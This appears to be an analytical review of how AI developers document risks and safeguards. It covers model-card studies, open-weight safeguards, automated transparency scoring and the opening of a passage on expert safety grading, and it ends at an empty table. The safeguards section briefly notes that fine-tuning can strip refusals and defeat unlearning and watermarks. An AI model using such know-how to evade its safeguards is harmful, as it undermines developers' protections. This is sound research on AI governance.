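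| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described training about four times as often as limitations. This may be partly because software can fill in some sections but not others. Automatic model-building tools wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections, but no tool at that time could work out a model's limitations from its training run.

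The share of cards with a Limitations section was also falling, by about 0.28 percentage points a week after adjusting for model type. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so recent uploads strongly influenced the totals.

Liang and colleagues defend their sorting method by noting that the program found a category for 89.5% of sections, but this does not show that it sorted them correctly. Rao and colleagues provide better support. They later searched the same 2022 cards with their own keywords and found risk-related sections in 17.3%. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, which found information about bias for 18%.

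### What the Limitations sections contained

Liang and colleagues used topic modelling to find out what developers wrote in these sections. A program split the sections into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. The researchers then merged overlapping groups and named the themes.

| Theme | Share of all Limitations sections | Share among the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
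| Limits of the training data | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| Limits of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% |

Developers described limitations of the data, for instance that a model trained on biomedical texts might do poorly on other subjects. They also described limitations of the model, both technical, such as a maximum input length, and social, such as biased predictions about minorities. Typical disclaimers warned that a model was for demonstration only or was not a tool for medical diagnosis.

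These percentages cover only cards that had a Limitations section. Fewer than 5% of all 32,111 cards discussed the limits of the model itself (27.2% of 17.4%). The three themes add up to 68.9%, so at least 31% of Limitations sections had no sentence that fit any of them.

Disclaimers were much more common among popular models, perhaps because these often come from organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect. This seems likelier than Liang and colleagues' suggestion that disclaimers are common because anyone can download and deploy the models, since people can download obscure models just as easily. The figure of 89.2% is based on fewer than 40 cards, because most of the top 100 had no Limitations section.

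Only 8.1% of the sections on uses warned against misuse, although the share was 44.6% among the top 100. The Evaluation sections mostly gave a single accuracy figure for a whole test set, not the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

### A trial of adding model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts more users. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

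The team added cards to 26 models in one week of November 2022 and to the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The effect of the new cards is then the difference between two changes:

effect = (change in downloads of models with new cards) − (change in downloads of comparison models)

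In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, which amounts to no effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for models with new cards and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

Chance is a more plausible reason for the difference between the two batches than the American Thanksgiving holiday, which the paper suggests may have hidden an effect in the first. Each batch was small, and downloads vary a lot. Thanksgiving is a poor explanation because it fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches received their new cards.

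Even the favourable result would not show that users value information about risk. The new cards differed from the old ones in every section, and people might use a model with a longer card just because of the code examples. The trial is better evidence of how long a card takes to write. A knowledgeable person could write a decent one in under an hour, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving out known limitations. Running a new risk evaluation would take much longer.

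### The AI Model Risk Catalog

Rao and colleagues studied a much larger collection. In July 2024 Hugging Face had 765,973 model repositories, of which 461,181 had a card. They searched the cards for sections that mentioned risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, then removed sections that were empty or that developers had copied.

| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
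|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| Cards that stated at least one risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards with unique risk text | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The 85% figure refers to the 54,448 cards that had a risk section but stated no risk. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left Hugging Face's default template unedited, so the section contained only a request for details. Most of the others referred readers to another model's card.

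Reading the 2,672 unique sections by hand would have taken too long, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which ones discussed risks and to rewrite each risk as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". In a check on 50 cards, its results matched those of human readers 90% of the time. The team then removed near-duplicates automatically, which left 3,588 risks, and two authors merged similar ones by hand to reach 2,863. The finished catalog links each risk to a particular model.

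GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. It classified each risk three times, and the team kept a category only if it came up at least twice. These labels matched human judgement for 84% of a sample of 50. The team later reviewed the catalog and found errors in less than 1% of it, but reviewers who can see a proposed label may accept it too readily. The 84% figure is therefore the safer guide, and at that level of agreement, differences of a few percentage points between categories are unreliable.

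Rao and colleagues compared their results with Liang's 2022 collection and found that the share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. The drop is much larger if empty sections are excluded. The share of cards with at least one stated risk fell from 13% (4,179 cards) in 2022 to 2.1% by 2024. The paper gives two different totals for the 2022 risk sections, and the higher one would make the 2022 share 16%.

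The number of cards that stated a risk more than doubled, to 9,668, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, so their share fell. Most of the new cards had no risk section, and most of the new risk sections were unedited copies of a template that Hugging Face presumably meant to prompt developers to think about risk.

### Which risks developers name and which they leave out

Two categories make up most of the risks developers report. Discrimination and toxicity account for 44%, including unfair discrimination (24%), toxic content (12%) and unequal performance across groups (8%). System failures and limitations account for another 37%, nearly all of it lack of capability or robustness.

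To see what developers leave out, Rao and colleagues compared model cards with the MIT Risk Repository, which represents researchers' concerns, and with the AI Incident Database, a collection of press reports on 869 cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
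| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Compared with real-world incidents, the largest omission in model cards is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada. Disinformation, surveillance and similar uses make up another 7%. When developers do mention malicious use, their descriptions can be too brief to help. The only risk found in one text-to-video model's card was "outputs realistic faces", which does not explain who might misuse the faces or how.

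This comparison probably exaggerates how many risks developers neglect. The incident database covers every kind of AI system, including warehouse robots, and journalists choose which incidents to report. A developer who publishes a small model for classifying film reviews has no reason to discuss deepfake fraud. A fairer test would compare each card with incidents involving the same type of model.

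Developers have less excuse for rarely mentioning privacy risks. Language models can repeat personal information from their training data, and 62% of the models in the catalog are language models. Yet privacy and security together make up only 3% of the risks developers name.

The way Rao and colleagues counted also affects the comparison. They included all 37,401 risk mentions from the cards, even copies, arguing that risks and harms recur in the other two sources as well. But the incident database groups all press reports of one event into a single incident, whereas a warning that a hundred developers copied counts a hundred times. The developers' percentages therefore partly reflect which cards people copy most.

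Some of the most useful entries in the catalog are narrow and technical. One developer warned about texts longer than 128 tokens, and another about errors caused by JPEG artifacts, the distortions that compression leaves in an image. Users can act on these warnings, but they can do very little with vague entries such as "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion".

### The 500 most-downloaded models

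Chae and colleagues examined only the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and recorded which governance documents each one had.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Every model with an acceptable use policy also had an explicit licence. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and Alibaba has a separate usage policy for them. Counting that policy would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. Neither figure measures whether anyone follows the policies.

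The paper does not define "safety-specific fields". A card probably counts as having them if it contains at least one word from a list of safety keywords, because the paper describes its analysis as covering keywords, policies and licences. It takes the keywords from a risk framework for generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and groups them into twelve categories. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256); and harmful bias (183).

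Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while most Qwen cards contained few. When a program mapped the cards by how similar their wording was, cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. Each large developer apparently uses its own house style for most of its models.

The sample of 500 contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. If a company releases one model in ten sizes and reuses the text, its choices count ten times. The 96 Qwen models may reflect only a handful of documentation decisions. Keyword counts also favour long cards, so some of Meta's and Google's lead may come from length alone.

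### Keywords that count the wrong text

Several words on the list are common in cards that have nothing to do with safety. The category for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes every word beginning with "capabilit", and the category for information security includes "capabilities". A card containing the phrase "strong coding capabilities" would therefore count in both. Both categories rank above bias, but Rao and colleagues found the opposite when they extracted actual risks. The samples differ, but the word "capabilities" is the most likely explanation for such a large reversal.

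Other keywords have the same problem:

- "Environment" counts as environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a software environment.
- "Synthetic" counts as obscene or abusive content, although developers often use it to describe training data.
- "Availability" counts as information security, so a note on where to download the model could qualify.
- "Replication" counts as intellectual property, although scientists use it for repeating an experiment.

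Even a genuine warning can be put in the wrong category. Liang and colleagues quote a card's warning against making images that "create hostile or alienating environments for people". The warning is about harassment, but it would be classed under environmental impact because of the word "environments".

The keyword list also omits "risk", "safety", "misuse", "toxic" and "limitation", so a card could carefully discuss the risks of misuse and not be counted. False positives probably outnumber these misses, because almost every developer writes about capabilities. If the 75.2% rests on these keywords, it is best read as an upper estimate of the share of popular models whose cards discuss safety at all.

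### How "75% mention safety" and "85% say nothing" can both be true

The two studies measured almost entirely different things. The next table lists their results alongside the 2022 baseline, each as a share of the models or cards in that study.

| | Liang and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of collection | October 2022 | July 2024 | January 2026 |
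| Sample | 32,111 cards | 461,181 cards | 500 most-downloaded models |
| What the result counts | A Limitations section | At least one stated risk | Safety-specific fields |
| Result | 17.4% | 2.1% | 75.2% |

Much of the difference comes from which cards were sampled. A company that expects millions of downloads has reasons to write a proper card, while a student uploading an experiment may not edit the template at all. Wu and colleagues found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18 popular cards they sampled. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that popular models' cards are more likely than the average card to discuss risk.

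The rest of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The examples below are from real cards. The last column applies a stricter standard from Chae and colleagues, who criticise safety sections for giving no test method, observed failures or conditions under which safety fails.

| Text in the card | Contains a safety keyword? | States a risk? | Gives evidence from a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
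| An unedited template headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" | Yes | No | No |
| A warning that the model "may have the same biases" as the original BERT model | Yes, if "biases" counts as "bias" | Yes, vaguely | No |
| A warning that the model ignores text beyond 1,024 tokens | No | Yes | No, but users can easily check it |

The unedited template accounts for most of Rao's 85%. A search for "bias" would match the template's heading even though the developer has written nothing about risk.

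The BERT disclaimer is more typical of a card that someone has tried to complete. BERT is a Google language model that many developers have fine-tuned. The warning is very likely true, but it does not specify which biases BERT has, how strong they are, or whether the developer checked for them in the fine-tuned model. An engineer deciding whether to use the model to screen job applicants would learn almost nothing from it. A keyword search would still count the disclaimer as safety information, and GPT-4o would probably extract a risk from it.

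Rao's standard for "substantive" is quite low, since a section passes if it names any risk. If the team had required test results, far more than 85% of the sections would have failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also reports that developers of 100 cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in a description for 99.99% of the models, but only 0.22% of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

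The tool found information about technical limitations in 16.7% of cases and about safety risks in 9.8%. These figures are probably too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although such statements are easy to find in popular cards, including the one for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Extraction tools can miss real content and keyword searches can count irrelevant words, so both need checking against a sample that people have read.

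Applying Rao's method to Chae's 500 models would show how much of the gap comes from the sample and how much from the method. This would take little work, since Rao's team has already processed five times as many unique sections.

### Copied cards

Model cards repeat risk text from other cards as well as from templates. Of the 9,668 cards that included a risk statement, only 2,672 had unique text, and about 7,000 repeated text from another card. Rao and colleagues suspect that many of these belong to models fine-tuned from a well-known model, with the original risk section left unchanged.

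Copying a base model's warnings into a fine-tuned model's card is reasonable up to a point, because the fine-tuned model usually inherits the base model's flaws and users are better off with the original warnings than with none. However, a copied statement that the model refuses dangerous requests may no longer be true after fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues propose a card template that would let developers refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, and would require them to repeat the safety tests after any significant change.

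Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* that many developers also base the structure of their cards on an existing card instead of the official template, so an omission can spread from one card to the next. They collected the cards of the 10,000 most-downloaded models and found most of them incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also identified 350 cards that Hugging Face staff had rewritten. Staff wrote some of the risk text on popular models, so that text may not reflect what developers think. Rao and colleagues treat the text in their catalog as the developers' own view, but their rule of keeping the most-downloaded copy makes the catalog more likely to include staff-written cards.

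Language models will make it even harder to tell who wrote a model card. Liu and colleagues built a system that writes a card from a model's research paper and code documentation. In human ratings, cards written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 7.28 for completeness, against 1.92 for cards written by people, with almost the same accuracy (6.56 against 6.66). The system can summarise tests that the developer has described, which would improve on an empty template. But it also answers a question about "foreseeable" harms, and a language model can give a plausible answer even if nobody has tested the model in question. As such tools spread, the share of completed risk sections could rise quickly without any increase in testing.

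### Whether popular models have better cards

Liang and colleagues found that cards for popular models were longer and more complete. The top 100 averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and were more than twice as likely to have a Limitations section. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between downloads and the number of safety keywords, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation (R² < 0.01).

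These findings are compatible because Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with one another. All 500 models were among the most popular of more than two million, so the sample could not show how popular models differ from obscure ones. Similarly, someone who studied only professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored, even though height greatly helps people become professionals.

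The narrow sample may be only part of the explanation. Liang's figures imply that even within the top 500 of 2022, the first 100 cards were about a third longer than the other 400 (521 words against 387). But Chae and colleagues counted safety keywords, and the longer cards may just contain more code examples and benchmark results. The leading models also changed between 2022 and 2026, and the many Qwen models now near the top have cards with few safety terms.

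Wu and colleagues used recent data to study a wider range of models. From 66,909 models that had at least two likes, were at least 180 days old and exceeded a minimum file size, they compared the 10% with the most downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card length was 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Card length still overlapped considerably between the groups. If one model were picked at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. None of the 31 features in the analysis measured whether a card discussed risks.

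None of this establishes that good documentation makes a model popular. Wu and colleagues only observed existing models, and Liang and colleagues' trial had mixed results. Research groups and large companies may be more likely both to build models people want and to write full cards for them.

Documentation of limitations and safety seems to vary with the type of developer. Erfan and colleagues found text on technical limitations for 49% of the models with both a linked paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of those with neither. Chae and colleagues found that safety keywords were more closely associated with who developed a model than with how popular it was.

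## What the reports of leading open models say about safeguards

Casper and colleagues looked for preparations against the particular dangers of open weights, such as someone fine-tuning away a model's refusals, in the model cards and technical reports of ten widely used language model families and six image and video models. Keyword counts cannot show whether a developer has made such preparations.

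For the language models, the team took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a foundation model in 2025, and picked each one's most-downloaded model as of 15 October that year. Llama 4 is not among the ten, perhaps because the team considered only models that work with one standard text-generation tool. The image and video models were ones that earlier research had linked to deepfakes.

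### Five safeguards for models that anyone can change

Safety-related data curation means removing hazardous material, such as texts on making pathogens, before training. A model acquires most of its knowledge during its first phase of training, and erasing knowledge afterwards is difficult. This filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as toxicity. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A model that never learned about pathogens can still answer questions about them if a user gives it a textbook.

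Tamper-resistant training aims to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm. Some methods, called unlearning, try to erase dangerous knowledge. The designers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even a longer attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

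In a tampering evaluation, the developer attacks its own model before release, for example by fine-tuning it on harmful data, then measures what the altered model can do. This gives the developer a realistic idea of what it is about to release, but it does not protect the model.

Staged release gives the developer time to correct mistakes. The developer might first let a small group use the model, or keep part of the model on its own servers, and watch for unexpected uses before publishing all the weights.

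Provenance methods help researchers identify a model they find in circulation and work out how others have changed it. A developer can build a watermark into the weights, and statistical tests can show whether two models share an ancestor. But common changes, such as fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model, can make current watermarks undetectable.

### What the documents mention

Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer had written about using each of five safeguards for safety. The table leaves out tamper-resistant training, staged release and provenance because none of the ten developers mentioned them.

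| Model family | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
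| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

Of the 50 possible entries for language models, 43 are blank. The count of six entries for data curation is somewhat generous, because some of the longer passages describe safety fine-tuning later in training rather than filtering of the original data. The report cited for Granite 3.3 is dated 2024, but IBM released the model in 2025, so its dedicated section probably describes an earlier version.

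Safeguards were documented less well for the image and video models. The developers of FLUX and Wan2.x wrote one to three sentences on data curation, and the other 28 of the 30 entries are blank. This is hard to excuse because modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and filtering training data is one of the few safeguards a user cannot simply switch off.

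### What a blank entry can mean

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean the developer did nothing. They did not judge the quality of the reported measures, and they state that the table is not a scorecard. A developer could describe a filter at length even if it barely works.

The study also left out safeguards that are not specific to open weights or that users can easily disable. DeepSeek-R1 therefore has a blank row, even though its safety training earned DeepSeek a point in the Index. The companion models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released to screen for harmful content do not count either. These exclusions make sense for a study of which safeguards remain after a model is downloaded, but because of them, a blank row does not show that a developer ignored safety.

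The paper offers three explanations for the blanks: developers do not use the safeguards, they use them without writing about them, or effective methods do not exist yet. The lack of effective methods is the most likely reason the reports don't mention tamper-resistant training and provenance, given how easily people can defeat the current techniques. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature.

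That explanation is much weaker for tampering evaluations, because a basic one takes few resources and OpenAI completed a thorough one. Staged release does not need new technology either. Some developers may have offered a model online before publishing its weights, but for commercial reasons and without ever describing it as a safety measure.

The table covers models from 2025, and DeepSeek has since reached version 4.1 (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026). In December 2026 DeepSeek also published a risk policy that covers two of the missing safeguards. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, if a model matches the strongest open-weight models, DeepSeek must test it without guardrails and consider a staged release before releasing its weights. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it can demonstrate an adequate safety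 margin.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will run these tests with its online service's protections switched off. If that is all they involve, they are less demanding than OpenAI's, because they show how a downloaded copy behaves as delivered, not after someone has retrained it. The policy is also a promise about future models, so it does not supply any of the missing information about R1.

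### Results for a whole family or for each release

Casper and colleagues treated a family such as Qwen3, which includes models of many sizes, as one model. The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted each model separately. It looked for safety results that it could match to each of the 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found such results for 31 models, nine of which had them by launch.

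SemiAnalysis counted specific findings on topics such as harmful output, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but not general statements that a developer had tested a model. It also did not apply a main model's results to other sizes or versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A developer that released ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of ten.

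The strict rule is defensible because a smaller version may behave differently, but it produces a much lower percentage than counting by model family would. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies, because they name and divide their releases differently. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% does not show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

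It also reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding does not depend on how one counts releases, and it agrees with the blank or nearly blank rows for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, although Casper and colleagues were looking for different things.

### Automated scoring in the AI Transparency Atlas

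For the *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Akhmadillo Mamirov, Faiaz Azmain and Hanyu Wang used language models to do the close reading, which takes experts a long time. Their scoring scheme gives safety much more weight than the Index does. Of its 100 points, 25 are for safety evaluations, on subjects such as jailbreaks and deception, and 20 are for critical risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety. Only 4 are for mitigations, and no item covers how a model behaves after someone has modified it.

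For each item, the software searches the web for model cards, reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the evidence as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Even if each model had only 23 items, that would be less than a tenth of a cent for each of 3,450 labels, including the searches, so the language models probably read short extracts rather than whole reports.

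The team reports that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Meta also appears in the top group in a chart. Together, the 50 models lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the Index, where xAI earned none of the ten points for risks and mitigations and Meta earned one. xAI may have scored higher in the *Atlas* because it had by then published a card for a newer model, Grok 4.1. This doesn't explain Meta's higher score, because the *Atlas* lists Llama 4, the model in the Index, among those studied. The most likely reason is that the software accepts a description of testing, such as the one in the Llama 4 card, whereas the Index requires numbers.

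The scores deserve limited trust. Using three language models reduces random mistakes, but not errors that all three share, such as overrating the same vague paragraph. The team reports no comparison with human scorers, and it describes the scheme as having 23 subsections although its table lists 36. At this price, such software would be useful for finding documents and obvious gaps, but the rankings need a human check before anyone relies on them.

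The team also analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias. These shares are far higher than those in the large counts of ordinary cards, so the sample probably leaned towards well-documented models. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so an auditor's program that searches for a few standard headings will miss much of what developers wrote.

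### Whether reading only the card misleads

An auditor who reads only the card can also miss whole documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much this matters for 26 code-writing models. It covered 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, meaning whether a developer obtained its data, labour and energy responsibly. These aspects included consent, privacy, wages and emissions.

A language model, Google's Gemma 4, answered five questions about each document and aspect:

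1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the developer considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something an outsider can verify, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of consecutive yes answers, starting from the first question, so it runs from 0 to 5. Xu and colleagues scored the cards first, then added other documents in steps, taking the best score for each aspect. The average score was 1.77 for the cards alone. It rose to 2.58 with the developer's documents linked in the card's metadata, to 2.71 with those linked in its text, and to 2.82 with documents by other organisations. The share of aspects with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%.

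Some aspects gained much more than others:

| Aspect | Card only | All linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 |
| Emissions and pollution | 0.19 | 1.35 |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Because Xu and colleagues kept the best score, adding documents could not lower the average, but the size of the increase is still informative. Most of the increase came from papers and other documents that a program can find through the metadata, so there is little reason for an automated audit to ignore them.

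The scoring is also better tested than the scoring in the *Atlas*. Gemma's scores exactly matched human ones in an estimated 76% of cases, based on a sample of 230. Two people independently scored 80 cases, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time and with Gemma 69% of the time.

Reading more documents changed the rankings. IBM's Granite models rose from sixth of ten families to first, partly because of dataset cards written by other organisations. OpenAI's gpt-oss ranked last when only its cards were read, and rose to eighth. Google's CodeGemma fell from second to fifth, partly because the program missed its technical report.

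Auditing all the documents instead of the cards alone also changed comparisons over time. Among large changes between one release and the next, the cards alone showed 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements, while all the documents together showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. A card-only audit can also miss a decline. None of the OLMo model cards gives emissions, so the cards show no change, but the technical reports gave figures for OLMo 1 and 2 and none for OLMo 3.

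Following links from model cards also creates errors. StarCoder2-15B received full marks for emissions because its card links to a paper with figures for two smaller models. The cards of two Qwen models link to code repositories that now describe Qwen3. Correcting such errors changed the overall averages by only a few hundredths of a point, but the errors can be serious for anyone assessing a single model.

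### What carries over to safety

The warning about cards also applies to safety. OpenAI's tampering evaluation of gpt-oss is in a separate paper, so someone who read only the repository page could easily underestimate what the company had disclosed. Matching evidence to the right version matters even more for safety than for emissions, because further training can remove a model's refusals. Chae and colleagues describe a related problem in which people who build on a model often cannot tell whether its safety behaviour came from its developer or was inherited from an earlier model.

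The gain would probably be smaller for safeguards. Coverage of privacy and fairness, two of the aspects closest to safety, improved a great deal when Xu and colleagues added papers. But Casper and colleagues had already read the technical reports, and most of their table was still blank. Their results resemble those for working conditions, where more reading turned up little because hardly anyone had written about the subject. Following links would also do little for the many small uploads on Hugging Face that have no paper.

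A larger study supports the view that much of the gap is real. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing open and closed models. They searched developers' websites for technical reports, blogs and press releases as well as cards. They still found that developers wrote little, and often superficially, about matters such as bias, privacy and harmful content, and that reporting on bias had declined.

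Independent researchers filled part of the gap. Reuel and colleagues found broader and more rigorous testing for bias and harmful content in 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. But outsiders cannot say authoritatively where the training data came from. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped people adopt the model or the law required them.

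### Formats for reporting safety tests

Even the most open developers may report safety results in a form that is hard to use. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found in *EvalCards* that OLMo 2's developers had published a single average over six safety datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, bias or something else. They found no specific safety evaluation for Qwen3-4B-Base, a version without chat training.

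The proposed format has separate rows for safety tests and for outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link to the report. This would make omissions easier to see. But it has no separate row for tests after fine-tuning, the gap most specific to open weights, and a developer could still enter one average for everything.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address a different problem: readers often cannot repeat a published test. In about 102,000 results covering safety and capabilities, they found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about a sixth. The card format draws on existing records, so it does not depend on developers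 filling in another form. Safety benchmarks rarely had results from the developer alone (0.8%, against 15.1% for tests of AI agents), so on safety the cards will mostly organise outsiders' findings.

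## Expert panels that grade the safety practices of open developers

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year, it has a panel of experts grade leading AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their models. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Four of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Beijing company Z.ai) are known largely for open-weight models, as Meta was until it launched Muse Spark.

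### How the panel reaches a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and handling severe risks |
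| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, lobbying |

For the 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from model cards, papers, company policies and news reports. They also used the results of safety benchmarks that other groups had run, so the grades depend partly on how models behave. Each company received a 34-question survey on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams.

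Seven experts volunteered as reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded only the areas that matched their expertise, using letters that run from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute then averaged their grades:

area score = sum of the reviewers' grades / number of reviewers

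overall score = sum of the six area scores / 6

Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

The institute rounds overall scores down to a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Press coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but xAI missed a D- by only 0.05. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed.

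### Judgement compared with yes-or-no points

A panel can judge how good a company's safety work is, which the Index's scorers do not attempt. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model. A clear statement like that can earn points under the Index's rules, but the panel graded the testing itself and gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment.

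Reviewers can also compare a policy with a company's conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. That evidence came from news reports, which the Index's scorers may not use.

Outsiders cannot check how the panel reached its grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how closely reviewers agreed. Very small differences between companies are therefore meaningless. For example, Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. If all seven reviewers graded an area, one reviewer who raised a company's grade there from F to D- would raise its overall score by 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, which is enough to reverse the order.

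The institute's own views on AI policy also affect its choice of indicators. Of the ten Information Sharing indicators, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could document its models very well and still disagree with that statement, so the second indicator is a poor measure of transparency.

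### The grades of Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral

| Company | Model assessed | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
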